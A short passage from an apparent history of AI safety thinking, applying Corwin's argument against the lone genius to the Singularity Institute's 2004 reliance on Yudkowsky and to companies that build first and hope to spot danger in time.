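Corwin did not apply his argument against the lone genius to safety himself, but it raises difficulties for both the Singularity Institute and companies that build first. In 2004 the Institute appealed for funds to pay one man, Yudkowsky, a subsistence salary so that he could continue his work on the theory. If individuals get stuck in their own ideas, relying on one person was a fragile way to do work the Institute considered essential. But Corwin also observed that the parts of a program often interact in ways its designer did not expect. A company that builds first and relies on noticing danger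 in time has to hope that none of those surprises is serious.
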